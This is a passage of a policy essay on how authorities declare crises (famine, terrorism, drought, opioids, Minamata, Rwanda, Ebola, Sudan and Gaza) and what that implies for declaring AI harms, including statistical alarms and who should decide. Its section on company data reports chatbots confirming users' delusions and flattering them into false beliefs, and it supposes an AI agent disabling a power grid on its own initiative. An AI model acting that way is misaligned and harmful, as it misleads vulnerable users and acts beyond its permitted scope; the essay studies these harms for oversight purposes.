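The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that UN agencies, charities and governments use to grade food crises. It has five phases, and famine is the worst. An area is in famine if it reaches three thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold for famine |
|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food |
| Malnutrition | At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height |
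| Deaths | At least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease |

In a district of 50,000 people, the last threshold is ten deaths a day. If nobody can weigh and measure the children, analysts can use upper-arm circumference instead, with a threshold of 15% of children.

War often makes it impossible to collect all this information, so the IPC grades its evidence. A famine classification based on "solid evidence" requires reliable data showing that the area has reached all three thresholds. With "reasonable evidence", reliable data show that the area has reached two thresholds, and analysts infer from other evidence that it has probably reached the third. The number of deaths is often missing because families may bury their dead without telling anyone. In August 2025 the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate on reasonable evidence, a finding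 that Israel disputed.

Famine analysts grade their evidence separately from the phase, which describes how bad conditions are, so classifying a famine on reasonable evidence does not mean it is milder. A similar grade would suit AI harm, since an authority might have a reliable count of the injured but only indirect evidence that an AI system was responsible.

The analysis usually begins with a working group in the affected country, made up of specialists from the government, UN agencies and charities. They compare the data with the thresholds and try to reach a consensus. If they find signs of famine or can't agree, the IPC's central office can call in the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts. The committee checks the methods and evidence, decides whether a famine classification is plausible, and publishes its reasons.

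The IPC only publishes a classification, and governments or senior UN officials may then declare a famine. In February 2017, for example, South Sudan's government and UN agencies declared a famine in parts of the country based on an IPC analysis. No treaty obliges anyone to send food when an area reaches Phase 5, although a famine finding puts donors under great pressure.

Because this division keeps the experts out of decisions about money and diplomacy, they can find that there is a famine without considering whether saying so would offend a government or frighten investors. The mpox committee lacked this protection. But the division also lets a government ignore the finding, and a government can prevent one by refusing to let the experts collect data.

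The thresholds also give poor early warning, because one of them measures deaths. The Somali famine of 2011 killed about a quarter of a million people, and roughly half of them may have died before the UN declared a famine in July. The IPC partly compensates by publishing forecasts and warnings that an area is at risk of famine. A scale for AI harm based on deaths would need similar forecasts, particularly for fast-moving events such as an attack on hospital networks.

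### How the US certifies an act of terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from certified attacks. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify an attack, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and cannot delegate the decision. Before Congress changed the law in 2015, the Treasury Secretary needed the agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of State.

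The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and the damage must generally occur in the United States. One or more individuals must have committed it in an effort to coerce the American public or influence the government by coercion. The Secretary cannot certify an act if total property and casualty insurance losses are $5 million or less.

That floor is the most likely reason the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing. The property and casualty claims seem to have been well below $5 million. Treating the injured cost far more, but health insurers paid much of that, and the Act does not cover health insurance. A bomb in a public park could kill fifty people and still fall below the floor if few businesses had claims.

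Certification can also hurt businesses that have declined terrorism cover, as many do. Their ordinary policies may exclude certified acts, but their insurers may have to pay if an act isn't certified. Federal payments begin only when the industry's losses exceed $200 million, so certifying an attack that caused $50 million in losses could cost these businesses money without bringing insurers any federal help.

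After the Boston Marathon bombing, insurers and businesses complained that they did not know whether or when the Treasury would decide if the attack counted as terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Congress ordered the Treasury to write rules for the process, and these now provide for a public notice when the Secretary is considering whether to certify an attack. The law still sets no deadline for the decision.

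No Treasury Secretary is known to have certified any event in the more than twenty years since the Act became law, so nobody knows how well the certification procedure works under pressure. Congress has renewed the programme several times, most recently in 2019, and it will end on 31 December 2027 unless Congress extends it again.

It would also fit AI harm badly. If a terrorist used an AI agent to disable a power grid, the Secretary could probably certify the attack. If the agent did the same thing on its own initiative, the losses would fall outside the Act, however large, because no individual would have tried to coerce anyone.

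### Speed, independence, openness and accountability

| | WHO emergency | Famine classification | Terrorism certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possible within days | Often weeks, because analysts need survey data | No deadline, and no completed case |
| Independence | Outside experts advise, but the Director-General selects them and decides | Independent experts review the finding, but need access to the area | A member of the president's cabinet decides |
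| Openness | Decision, reasons and committee's views | Evidence, methods and confidence | Public notice and decision |
| Accountability | Answers to member states | Other experts can check the work; no one has to act on it | Answers to the president and Congress; no court review |

The WHO is fast because one person can decide on incomplete evidence. The IPC is more independent, partly because it has so little power. Governments would probably interfere more if its classifications automatically cost them money. The Treasury's procedure has the clearest legal effect and the weakest protection against a bad decision.

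The WHO names a disease, the IPC names a district, and the Treasury certifies an attack, so none of them has to blame a company. A declaration about AI might name a product worth billions of dollars. The developer would have good reason to sue, and a false finding could do serious damage. The developer should therefore have a chance to respond before a declaration names its product, but only within a short, fixed period. The WHO's rule for affected governments would work well here, because it gives them a hearing but no right to delay the decision.

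An official who never has to explain inaction can avoid a difficult case by leaving it undecided. When an authority's experts find that an AI-caused event has crossed a threshold and the authority decides not to declare, it should have to publish its reasons.

### Who could decide for AI

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the likely candidates, including the power to evaluate the most capable models. But it has no express power to declare an AI harm severe or catastrophic, and no severity scale. It would also need data on injuries from hospitals and national regulators. Its independence is doubtful because it belongs to the Commission and supervises the models whose harms it would judge. Declaring a harm severe or catastrophic might therefore mean admitting that its own supervision had failed.

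California's Office of Emergency Services could decide very quickly, because it already receives developers' incident reports and works closely with the governor. But SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or compel a developer to hand over logs. It would also see only part of a harm that was spread over many states and countries.

Chatham House considers the national AI safety institutes strong candidates to serve as the trusted technical authority. They already test models together, and their agreements with developers give them access that other public bodies lack. Chatham House recommends giving them formal roles in crisis response and placing their staff closer to political leaders. It acknowledges that governments would have to settle rivalries between the institutes and other agencies, and secure the institutes' legitimacy and funding.

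The main difficulty, raised by The Future Society, is that developers could stop giving the institutes voluntary access to models if the institutes had enforcement powers. Letting the institute classify events while a minister makes the declaration would reduce this problem, as it does for famine analysts. Developers might still withhold access, because they would know that an unfavorable classification could lead to a shutdown. The institute would probably also need a legal right to the evidence.

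A UN body could cover harm that crosses borders. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which it could do without waiting for a treaty. The same paper warns that forums requiring consensus are likely to be too slow in an emergency. A UN office would also lack the WHO's most useful legal advantage, which is that almost every country must notify the WHO of certain events within 24 hours. Without this, UN officials might first hear of an AI disaster from the news.

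An independent centre could work like Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates cyberattacks without asking a minister. It could act quickly and would have no record as a regulator to defend. But it would have no right to see developers' logs, it would need funding that did not come mainly from AI companies, and nobody would have to act on its ratings. The IPC also has little legal power, but the UN agencies that deliver food take part in producing its findings, so they have reason to trust them. An AI centre would need similar support from hospitals, insurers and emergency services.

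### Proposals for a coordinator

*Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, is about who would lead the response to an AI crisis. Australia's crisis framework assigns each type of hazard to a minister and a coordinating department. AI has no entry of its own. The closest match is a cyber incident, for which the cybersecurity minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

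Grundy and Sadler argue that the match is poor because Australia defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Someone could learn to make a biological weapon from a chatbot without affecting any of these. Officials could then lose time working out who is in charge, and might call in network engineers when they need biologists.

One proposal for Australia would make AI incidents a separate category, with a plan that settles in advance who can authorise a measure such as restricting access to a model. The National Coordination Mechanism, which brings governments and companies together in a crisis, would include AI developers and data centre operators. This would solve much of the coordination problem at little cost. However, it would not set the level of harm required for a declaration, and Australian law would be hard to enforce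 against most of the developers involved because they would be abroad.

China has done more of this planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's guide for generative AI services sorts security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers everything from prevention to recovery. They define an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. A shared threshold would let officials use disaster procedures they already know. But according to the paper, mechanisms for preparing for AI emergencies "remain underdeveloped".

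For international cases, Chatham House recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. The network of AI safety institutes would most likely host them. Such teams could help a small country that has no AI institute. Countries outside the alliance might trust the findings less, especially if the teams blamed a Chinese model or cleared an American one. Gomez and colleagues' eight-step test could help decide which incidents to send to an international body, but that body would still have to be created.

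The most practical arrangement for now is probably a national one that separates classification from declaration. An AI institute and the relevant safety regulator, such as the one for medicines, would classify the event and grade their evidence. A named minister would then have 48 hours to declare or publish reasons for refusing, and the developer could respond in that time. If the event was spreading by the hour, the minister could declare first and have the experts review the decision within two days, as the WHO did with Ebola. Each government could set this up by itself, but it would need a law giving the institute access to developers' evidence and agreements with other countries to obtain evidence held abroad.

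## How to declare harm that has no starting event

A minister who has 48 hours to declare an emergency needs to know when the 48 hours begin. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital network, they clearly begin at the shutdown. But if a chatbot makes a small share of its users slightly more ill every week for years, no single event starts the 48 hours, and the total harm can become very large before any rule requires a decision.

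### Why rules built on single events miss it

Most rules for AI compare one incident at a time with a threshold. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one suicide a week across the EU. Its provider might have to report each death, but the EU has no higher severity class for the year's 52 deaths combined. California's threshold of more than 50 casualties would not cover them either, because it applies to a single incident. A rule that adds related incidents together, like the one for European banks, helps only if someone can list the incidents. When a user becomes a little more isolated or paranoid each month, there may never be an incident to list.

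Deadlines that run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident cause a similar problem, because it is hard to say which day a company became aware that its users' mental health was slowly getting worse.

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for ongoing, low-level harm across many people, with no clear start or end. Their examples are psychological harm from conversations with AI, cumulative manipulation, and a gradual decline in the reliability of public information. Unlike what the OECD calls a hazard, a standing condition is already hurting people.

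Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a continuous, worldwide harm always meets any test of whether it is spreading or crossing borders. If officials treat meeting the test as a trigger, the trigger is always active, and they can't use it to judge whether this month is worse than last month. Ignoring the test leaves them without a trigger.

Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal change instead. They take the idea from finance, where banks expect to lose some money to fraud and escalate the matter only when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

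- agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies describe the same thing;
- monitor those categories continuously, in place of occasional research reports;
- set tolerances, so that a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase or the crossing of a fixed level becomes a reportable event.

The last step includes a fixed level because an authority that looked only for change would miss any harm that stayed constant. A product that injured 400 people every week would injure 20,800 a year without ever causing an abnormal week. The authority therefore needs one limit on how fast a harm grows and another on how large it may be, even if it is stable.

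### Drought, opioids and mercury poisoning

Drought also builds up slowly, yet the US government declares it almost automatically. A weekly map called the Drought Monitor grades drought from D1 (moderate) to D4 (exceptional), relative to what is normal for the place and season. Under the Farm Service Agency's *Disaster Designation Process* (2012), the Secretary of Agriculture designates a county as a disaster area if any part of it stays at D2 (severe) for eight consecutive weeks of the growing season, or reaches D3 (extreme) or worse at any time during the season. The agency calls the process "nearly" automatic because its staff still have to identify the counties and prepare the notice.

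The trigger is therefore how long a drought stays at a given level, so nobody has to decide when it began. Before 2012, a designation needed a request from a governor or tribal council and passed through several layers of officials. The process is still slower for floods and most other disasters. According to a Farm Service Agency fact sheet, officials usually have to show that the county lost at least 30% of a crop, and county and state boards review the evidence.

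The fast route can cover places that were not harmed. During the consultation on the 2012 rule, people objected that a whole county could qualify because one corner of it was dry. The agency replied that farmers must still prove their own losses to get help, so those unaffected by the drought would probably receive nothing. A declaration that is easy to trigger does little damage if someone checks each application for help.

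The people who draw the map also rely on their own judgement and a network of more than 450 experts, according to a leaflet on the Ohio House website. They use this discretion when they grade the whole country each week, not when a decision is made about a particular county. This probably makes it harder, though not impossible, to favour one place.

The number of weeks is a policy choice, and Congress has changed it in a separate programme that pays ranchers for lost grazing. The trigger for a one-month payment fell from eight consecutive weeks of severe drought to four, as the Farm Service Agency (2026) explains. Ranchers can also get two months' payment if drought is severe in seven weeks out of eight. This rule allows for one wetter week, which would restart a consecutive count. A county with seven weeks of severe drought, one slightly better week and seven more severe weeks would never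 reach eight in a row, despite having severe drought in 14 of 15 weeks.

The eight-week rule still applies to county designations. The Department of Agriculture used it in May 2026 for counties in five states, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Designates Multiple States as Natural Disaster Areas Due to Severe Drought* (2026). The Farm Service Agency (2025) applied the same test to drought losses in a relief programme worth about $16 billion, which also covered other disasters.

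The US opioid emergency had no starting event. Deaths from opioid overdoses rose by an average of roughly 10% a year, from about 8,000 in 1999 to more than 42,000 in 2016, and no single year forced a decision. In July 2017, a commission appointed by President Trump urged him to declare an emergency, noting that drug overdoses of all kinds were killing as many Americans every three weeks as the 11 September attacks had. On 26 October, at Trump's direction, the acting health secretary declared a public health emergency.

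Deaths had been far above their 1999 level for more than a decade before a commission's recommendation, and a president willing to accept it, finally triggered the declaration. A declaration of this kind lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it. Successive secretaries renewed this one for years, both while deaths were rising and while they were falling.

In Japan, the delay had more to do with assigning blame. Minamata disease is a form of mercury poisoning named after the town where the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into the sea. People who ate the local fish suffered numbness, loss of coordination and convulsions, and many died. A doctor at the company's hospital reported the disease to the local health office in May 1956, although the factory had been using the process responsible since the 1930s. By 1959, researchers at Kumamoto University had identified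 organic mercury as the likely cause. The government did not officially attribute the disease to the factory's pollution until September 1968.

By then the government had known the main scientific finding for nine years. Two things had changed in that time. In 1965 doctors found a second outbreak in Niigata, downstream from another company's factory, which made it much harder to argue that Minamata had a peculiar local cause. In May 1968 Chisso stopped using the process that produced the mercury, so recognising the disease no longer threatened production. It is hard to know which change mattered more.

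Drought was the only one of these three harms for which officials had written a trigger in advance, and the only one they declared promptly. The comparison makes the drought rule look slightly more effective than it is, because a drought designation blames nobody and costs the government relatively little. A declaration about a chatbot would be more like Minamata, where a company had reason to dispute the cause. That makes it more important to agree on the trigger before anyone knows which company it will affect.

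### A statistical alarm

An alarm for a standing condition has to distinguish a real increase from ordinary variation. Suppose hospitals in one country normally admit 400 people a week with psychosis. If admissions are independent and the underlying rate is steady, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average, or 20. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 460 admissions, which would happen by chance only about once a decade.

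Suppose admissions begin to rise by 2% a week. Officials who compare each week with the one before can expect an increase of 8 cases in the first week. Because both weekly counts vary randomly, the difference between them varies more than either count does, with a standard deviation of about 28. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only after a jump of 85 cases. The table shows the expected figures as the rise continues.

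| Week | Expected cases | Rise on the week before | Jump needed to trip the week-to-week alarm | Cases above the original 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 8 | 85 | 8 |
| 8 | 469 | 9 | 91 | 69 |
| 26 | 669 | 13 | 109 | 269 |
| 52 | 1,120 | 22 | 141 | 720 |

The trend alone never sets off the week-to-week alarm, although a random jump might. After a year, admissions are 2.8 times their original level and nearly 16,000 extra people have gone into hospital. Against a fixed baseline of 400, the expected count passes 460 in week 8. The two alarms use the same data and standard of evidence, and differ only in what they compare each week with.

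Opioid deaths grew more slowly than this, but a fixed baseline would still have worked. With 8,000 deaths a year, chance variation is about 90, so a 10% increase, or 800 deaths, is far outside it. An alarm based on the 1999 total would have sounded within about two years. It might not have led anyone to act, since health officials knew that deaths were rising long before 2017.

An alarm with a fixed weekly threshold is still slow to detect a small, lasting increase. If admissions rose to 420 a week and stayed there, more than 1,000 extra people would go into hospital each year, but most weeks would remain well below 460. On average, the alarm would take about eight months to sound.

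Cumulative-sum monitoring, often called CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small excesses. Factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Officials start a running total at zero. Each week they add the number of cases, x, and subtract the baseline plus a small allowance, here 400 + 10. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + x − 410).

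The alarm sounds when the total reaches 100. The allowance of 10 stops ordinary variation from building up in the total, and chance alone would set off this alarm less than once a decade on average. If admissions stay at 420, the total grows by about 10 a week and reaches 100 in about ten weeks, whereas the simple alarm would take eight months. With the 2% weekly rise, the expected total passes 100 in week 6, two weeks before the simple alarm.

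Psychiatric admissions may rise after holidays or when doctors change how they diagnose, so the true standard deviation might be 40 instead of 20. An alarm set at 460 would then go off by chance about once every 15 weeks, and officials would soon ignore it. They should estimate the variation from several years of past data before choosing the limit.

If a chatbot gained 2% more users every week, the number of ill users would grow by 2% a week even if the product had become no more dangerous. An authority should therefore track the share of users who are ill, to see whether the product is becoming more dangerous, as well as the total, to see how many people need help.

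Even a perfect alarm would only show that something had changed. Investigators would still have to estimate the attributable fraction before blaming the AI system. The alarm should trigger that investigation, which should have a deadline, and any declaration should wait for the result.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Two AI companies have published figures that resemble the start of such monitoring. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show certain signs in a given week. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

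| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

People often misquote these figures. Gomez and colleagues, for example, apply OpenAI's 0.07% figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking together, but it covers only psychosis and mania. Adding the rows may also count the same person more than once, because one person can show several signs. Depending on the overlap, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million people.

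These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The figures also measure what users write, not how well the chatbot responds. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but the 0.07% could have stayed the same even if every response had become perfect.

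A better measure of risk would be the number of vulnerable users who receive a bad response. OpenAI reported the percentage by which these responses fell in real use, but not how often they still occurred. It published absolute scores for test conversations, but it had chosen these for their difficulty, and they do not represent normal use.

Rare conditions are also hard to measure accurately. OpenAI accepts that its system flags some people wrongly, because a stricter system would miss too many real cases. Suppose 500 of a million users have symptoms, and the system detects 450 of them but also wrongly flags 250 other users (0.025%), for a total of 700, or 0.07% of all users. If a software change then doubled the rate of wrong flags, the total would rise to 950, a 36% increase in reported cases with no change in how many users have symptoms.

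At ChatGPT's size, measurement errors matter far more than chance variation. With 560,000 people flagged in a week, three standard deviations come to about 2,200 people, or 0.4% of the total. An alarm set at that level would go off if the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.071%, and almost any adjustment to the detection system could cause a rise that small. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. An authority would do better to choose a tolerance based on a meaningful increase in harm, such as 20%, and to require companies to run the old and new detection systems side by side whenever they make a change.

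Anthropic's figures concern a different kind of harm, "disempowerment", defined as a person having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not truly their own, or acting against their values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was potential "reality distortion", for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000, according to Anthropic's summary.

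A conversation can have the "potential" for harm without changing what the user believes or does, so Sharma and colleagues separately looked for signs of such changes. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users seemed to have taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret an action may never tell the chatbot. They also don't measure how often Claude caused harm, because the researchers could see only the conversations and had no comparison group.

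OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of weekly users, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If someone has 20 conversations a week and each independently has a 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential, their chance of at least one such conversation that week is about 1.5%, roughly 20 times OpenAI's figure. These conversations are probably concentrated among a small number of people, which would make the share of users affected much lower. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how concentrated they are.

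Sharma and colleagues also found the kind of abnormal change that a tolerance is meant to detect. In more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models. But the overall increase was gradual, and it could also have come from a change in who rated conversations or from users' growing willingness to discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it, because the rates also rose within those topics.

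An authority monitoring these data in the summer of 2025 would have had good reason to open an inquiry but very little basis for a declaration. It could have asked Anthropic to run the old and new models on the same conversations, which would have helped separate a change in the model from a change in its users.

### Who sets the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether a harm is declared. OpenAI published its 0.07% figure in October 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT, so using that figure as the baseline would treat any harm already present by then as normal. Data on hospital admissions and suicides from before late 2022 would give a baseline without modern chatbots, but the COVID-19 pandemic affected mental health in the years just before then.

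Officials can also lose a baseline by updating it. In the hospital example, if they reset the baseline after a year of 2% weekly increases, the new baseline would be 1,120 admissions and the alarm threshold would rise to about 1,220. Treating the first year's higher admissions as normal would make the alarm less sensitive in the second year. An authority should keep the original baseline on record and publish its reasons whenever it adopts a new one.

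Companies have an interest in a high baseline. Gomez and colleagues warn that if governments set tolerances before agreeing on categories and monitoring, developers will in effect choose their own baselines. One company might count only users who describe hallucinations, while another also counts users with mild paranoia. The second company would look more dangerous because it counted more carefully. A public body should set the baseline, as Congress and the Department of Agriculture do for drought, even if companies supply most of the numbers.

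Another fair objection to a baseline is that it implies some amount of harm is acceptable, which is uncomfortable when the harm is suicide. But without a baseline, society still tolerates whatever amount occurs, without anyone having to justify it.

### Who holds the data

Only AI companies can see most conversations with their chatbots, whereas anyone with a rain gauge can measure a drought and coroners record overdose deaths. The companies may not keep the evidence for long, either. Anthropic retains ordinary conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in conversations that users had rated, and those users may well differ from everyone else. Companies could solve much of this problem by storing weekly counts for each category after deleting the conversations, which would also be better for privacy than keeping the conversations.

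No single company's data would be enough. If a thousand vulnerable users moved from one chatbot to another, the first company's figures would improve and the second's would get worse, with no change in the total. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore call for shared definitions and data-sharing agreements. They also point out that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

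Combining data also makes small increases easier to detect. A rise of 15% triggers an alert in a country with 400 cases a week, but a region with 4 cases a week would need a rise of 150%.

User complaints are a poor substitute for this monitoring. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. This was true even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A rule that relied on complaints would therefore miss a chatbot that flatters users into a delusion, even though it would catch one that insults them.

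Making these figures a trigger could also discourage companies from collecting them. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs voluntarily, and a company that never looked for psychosis among its users would have nothing to report. A declaration based on voluntary figures would therefore punish the most open companies. The law would need to require every large provider to make the same measurements and let independent auditors check them. Hospitals, coroners and crisis lines could supply evidence that no AI company controls, although they would need to start asking about chatbot use.

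### Whether "emergency" is the right word

An emergency is normally sudden and temporary, unlike a standing condition. When officials renew an emergency declaration every 90 days for years, it becomes an ordinary policy that is still called an emergency. The declaration may also provide less help than the word "emergency" suggests. The federal fund for public health emergencies contained only about $57,000 when the opioid declaration made it available.

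There is still a case for calling a slow harm an emergency, because the word attracts attention and slow harms rarely get enough. Opioid overdoses had killed thousands of people each year since the 1990s, and the emergency declaration at least made clear that the government regarded this as abnormal. In many countries, an emergency is also the only legal status that gives officials extra powers quickly.

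However, the word "disaster" loses force when it is used often. The Farm Service Agency's fact sheet describes disaster designations as "quite common", even in years of record crop production. This matters little when the audience is farmers looking for loans. But if a government declared an AI emergency every few months, the public could not tell which one required them to stop using a product immediately.

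Minamata suggests a better model for harm that is large but stable. For twelve years, the victims lacked an official finding that the factory had poisoned them, and such a finding doesn't have to claim that the harm was sudden. An authority could formally recognise an ongoing condition, state the estimated number of people affected and its confidence in the cause, and update the figures every year. The finding would not need an exact start date or an end date. One Farm Service Agency notice for Texas gives no end date for a drought, describing it as "occurring September 17, 2024, and continuing".

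The authority could then reserve the word "emergency" for an abnormal increase. Borrowing from the grazing rule, it might open an urgent inquiry when the rate of a serious harm was at least 20% above a fixed baseline in seven weeks out of eight. The experts would have two weeks to check whether a change in measurement or in the number of users explained the increase, and the minister's 48 hours would begin when they delivered their findings.

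## Political pressure on the decision

Even with clear findings and a deadline, a minister may have political reasons to refuse a justified declaration or make an unjustified one. Officials have avoided or disputed findings of genocide, epidemic disease and famine, often because of the consequences they expected. Political pressure can also encourage declarations. US presidents, for example, appear to declare more disasters in states where the vote is close.

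### Why officials delayed over Rwanda and Ebola

In April 1994, extremists in Rwanda's government and army began killing members of the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutu. They killed nearly a million people in about 100 days, according to Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of declassified US documents on the genocide.

On 1 May, Pentagon officials wrote in a discussion paper: "Genocide finding could commit [the US government] to 'do something.'" They were relaying a concern from the State Department's lawyers, which may be why Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide* attributes the paper to that department.

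The legal worry did not last long. On 16 May a State Department lawyer found "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred. Five days later, senior officials advised Secretary of State Warren Christopher that using the word "genocide" would create no legal obligation. Christopher allowed officials to say that "acts of genocide have occurred". When a reporter asked how many such acts make a genocide, the department's spokesperson said she was not in a position to answer. Christopher did not publicly call the killings "genocide" until 10 June.

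An email released later gives a better explanation for the caution. On 26 May Alan Kreczko, a legal adviser at the National Security Council, wrote that a finding of genocide would not oblige the US to act but would "increase political pressure to do something about it" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014). The government had already decided against sending troops to Kigali, the capital, and a finding would have made that policy harder to defend. Using the word earlier may not have saved lives, because the US was also discouraging a strong UN force. But the case suggests that officials would still face pressure to avoid a declaration even if it had no legal effects.

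The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an international emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. By 4 June, senior staff in Africa had proposed a declaration. According to internal documents in the Associated Press's *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, one director in Geneva saw a declaration as a "last resort". According to a 10 June memo to the Director-General, declaring an emergency, or even convening the expert committee, "could be seen as a hostile act".

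Officials worried about the affected countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca. Guinea reported only confirmed cases, and a WHO Ebola expert wrote that it did so to reassure foreigners working in its mines.

The WHO denied that politics had influenced the decision. Its officials argued that it had responded strongly without a declaration, and that declaring an emergency could lead other countries to restrict travel instead of sending help. They also said that West Africa's borders were so porous that spread between neighbours was not enough to make the emergency international. On this view, it became international only in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Nigeria. CTV News reported that Christopher Stokes of Doctors Without Borders replied that an epidemic in three countries was already international.

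Stokes's argument is stronger, because the WHO's criteria concerned the risk of spread to other countries and made no exception for neighbours. The fear of travel restrictions was reasonable, but some neighbouring countries restricted travel that summer as the disease spread. The WHO could have declared the emergency and advised against such restrictions in the same statement.

### Governments that disputed famine findings

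Sudan's government had more control over the experts than Guinea's did, because it headed the IPC's analysis group there. Reuters found that the government's obstruction delayed a famine finding for the Zamzam displacement camp by months. The agriculture minister suspended Sudan's participation on 23 December 2024, the day before the IPC was due to report famine in five areas.

In his letter, described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024), the minister accused the IPC of undermining Sudan's "sovereignty and dignity". He also raised technical objections, arguing that the malnutrition data were out of date, that the summer's crops had grown well, and that the IPC could not reliably collect data in areas held by the Rapid Support Forces, the army's opponent in the civil war. After the report appeared, the foreign ministry called it "essentially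 speculative" and complained that the IPC had not consulted the government's technical team on the final version, according to AFP's *Sudan government rejects UN-backed famine declaration*.

Some of these objections were plausible, since war makes data unreliable, but they carry less weight coming from a government accused of blocking aid workers and assessments. According to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024), the IPC replied that restrictions on access were hiding the situation. A good national harvest would not rule out famine, because people in a besieged camp can starve while other regions have food.

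After the withdrawal, the IPC still classified famine in the towns of El Fasher and Kadugli in September 2025, according to an IPC alert (2026). The withdrawal may have made the IPC's findings less complete. In May, the IPC (2026) warned that conditions in some isolated areas were probably underreported. The government has not changed its position. In November 2026, the army chief urged the national media to confront "famine rumours" (Ayin's *Hiding Sudan's Famine*).

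Other governments have used similar methods. Ethiopia stopped working with the IPC after a 2021 finding it disliked. In Myanmar, the IPC removed its own assessment from its website because it feared for the researchers' safety.

Pressure can also come from a funder. In the 1980s, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which it funded to forecast food crises. On the same day as the Sudanese minister's letter, FEWS NET warned that northern Gaza had probably passed two of the three famine thresholds. It blamed Israel's "near-total blockade" of food, as quoted by Common Dreams. The US ambassador to Israel publicly called the warning inaccurate and irresponsible, and within days FEWS NET withdrew it at USAID's request.

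*Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024) gives both sides' reasons. The ambassador argued that nobody knew how many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people in the area had recently fled. USAID said that it had raised discrepancies in the population figures before publication and that FEWS NET had not resolved them. FEWS NET had stated in the report that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained.

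The arithmetic helps explain that claim. FEWS NET expected between 2 and 15 people a day to die of hunger and related illness by March. Those figures match the famine threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day for populations of 10,000 and 75,000. The uncertainty about population therefore changed the expected number of deaths much more than the expected rate. It could still have affected other parts of the analysis, such as the amount of food per person.

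USAID may have had honest technical doubts, but the US was also Israel's main military supplier and had recently decided not to restrict that support over aid access. A famine warning made that decision look worse. Once USAID, as the funder, had gotten the warning withdrawn, outsiders had no good way to tell which motive mattered more. USAID could have published its objections and left the warning in place.

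### The Gaza finding of August 2025

The best-documented dispute is over the famine finding for Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) confirmed famine there on 22 August with "reasonable evidence". Israel formally asked for a retraction five days later (Reuters, 2025). It also threatened to press donors to freeze the IPC's funding (Fox News, *Israel slams UN-backed famine report for using Hamas data*).

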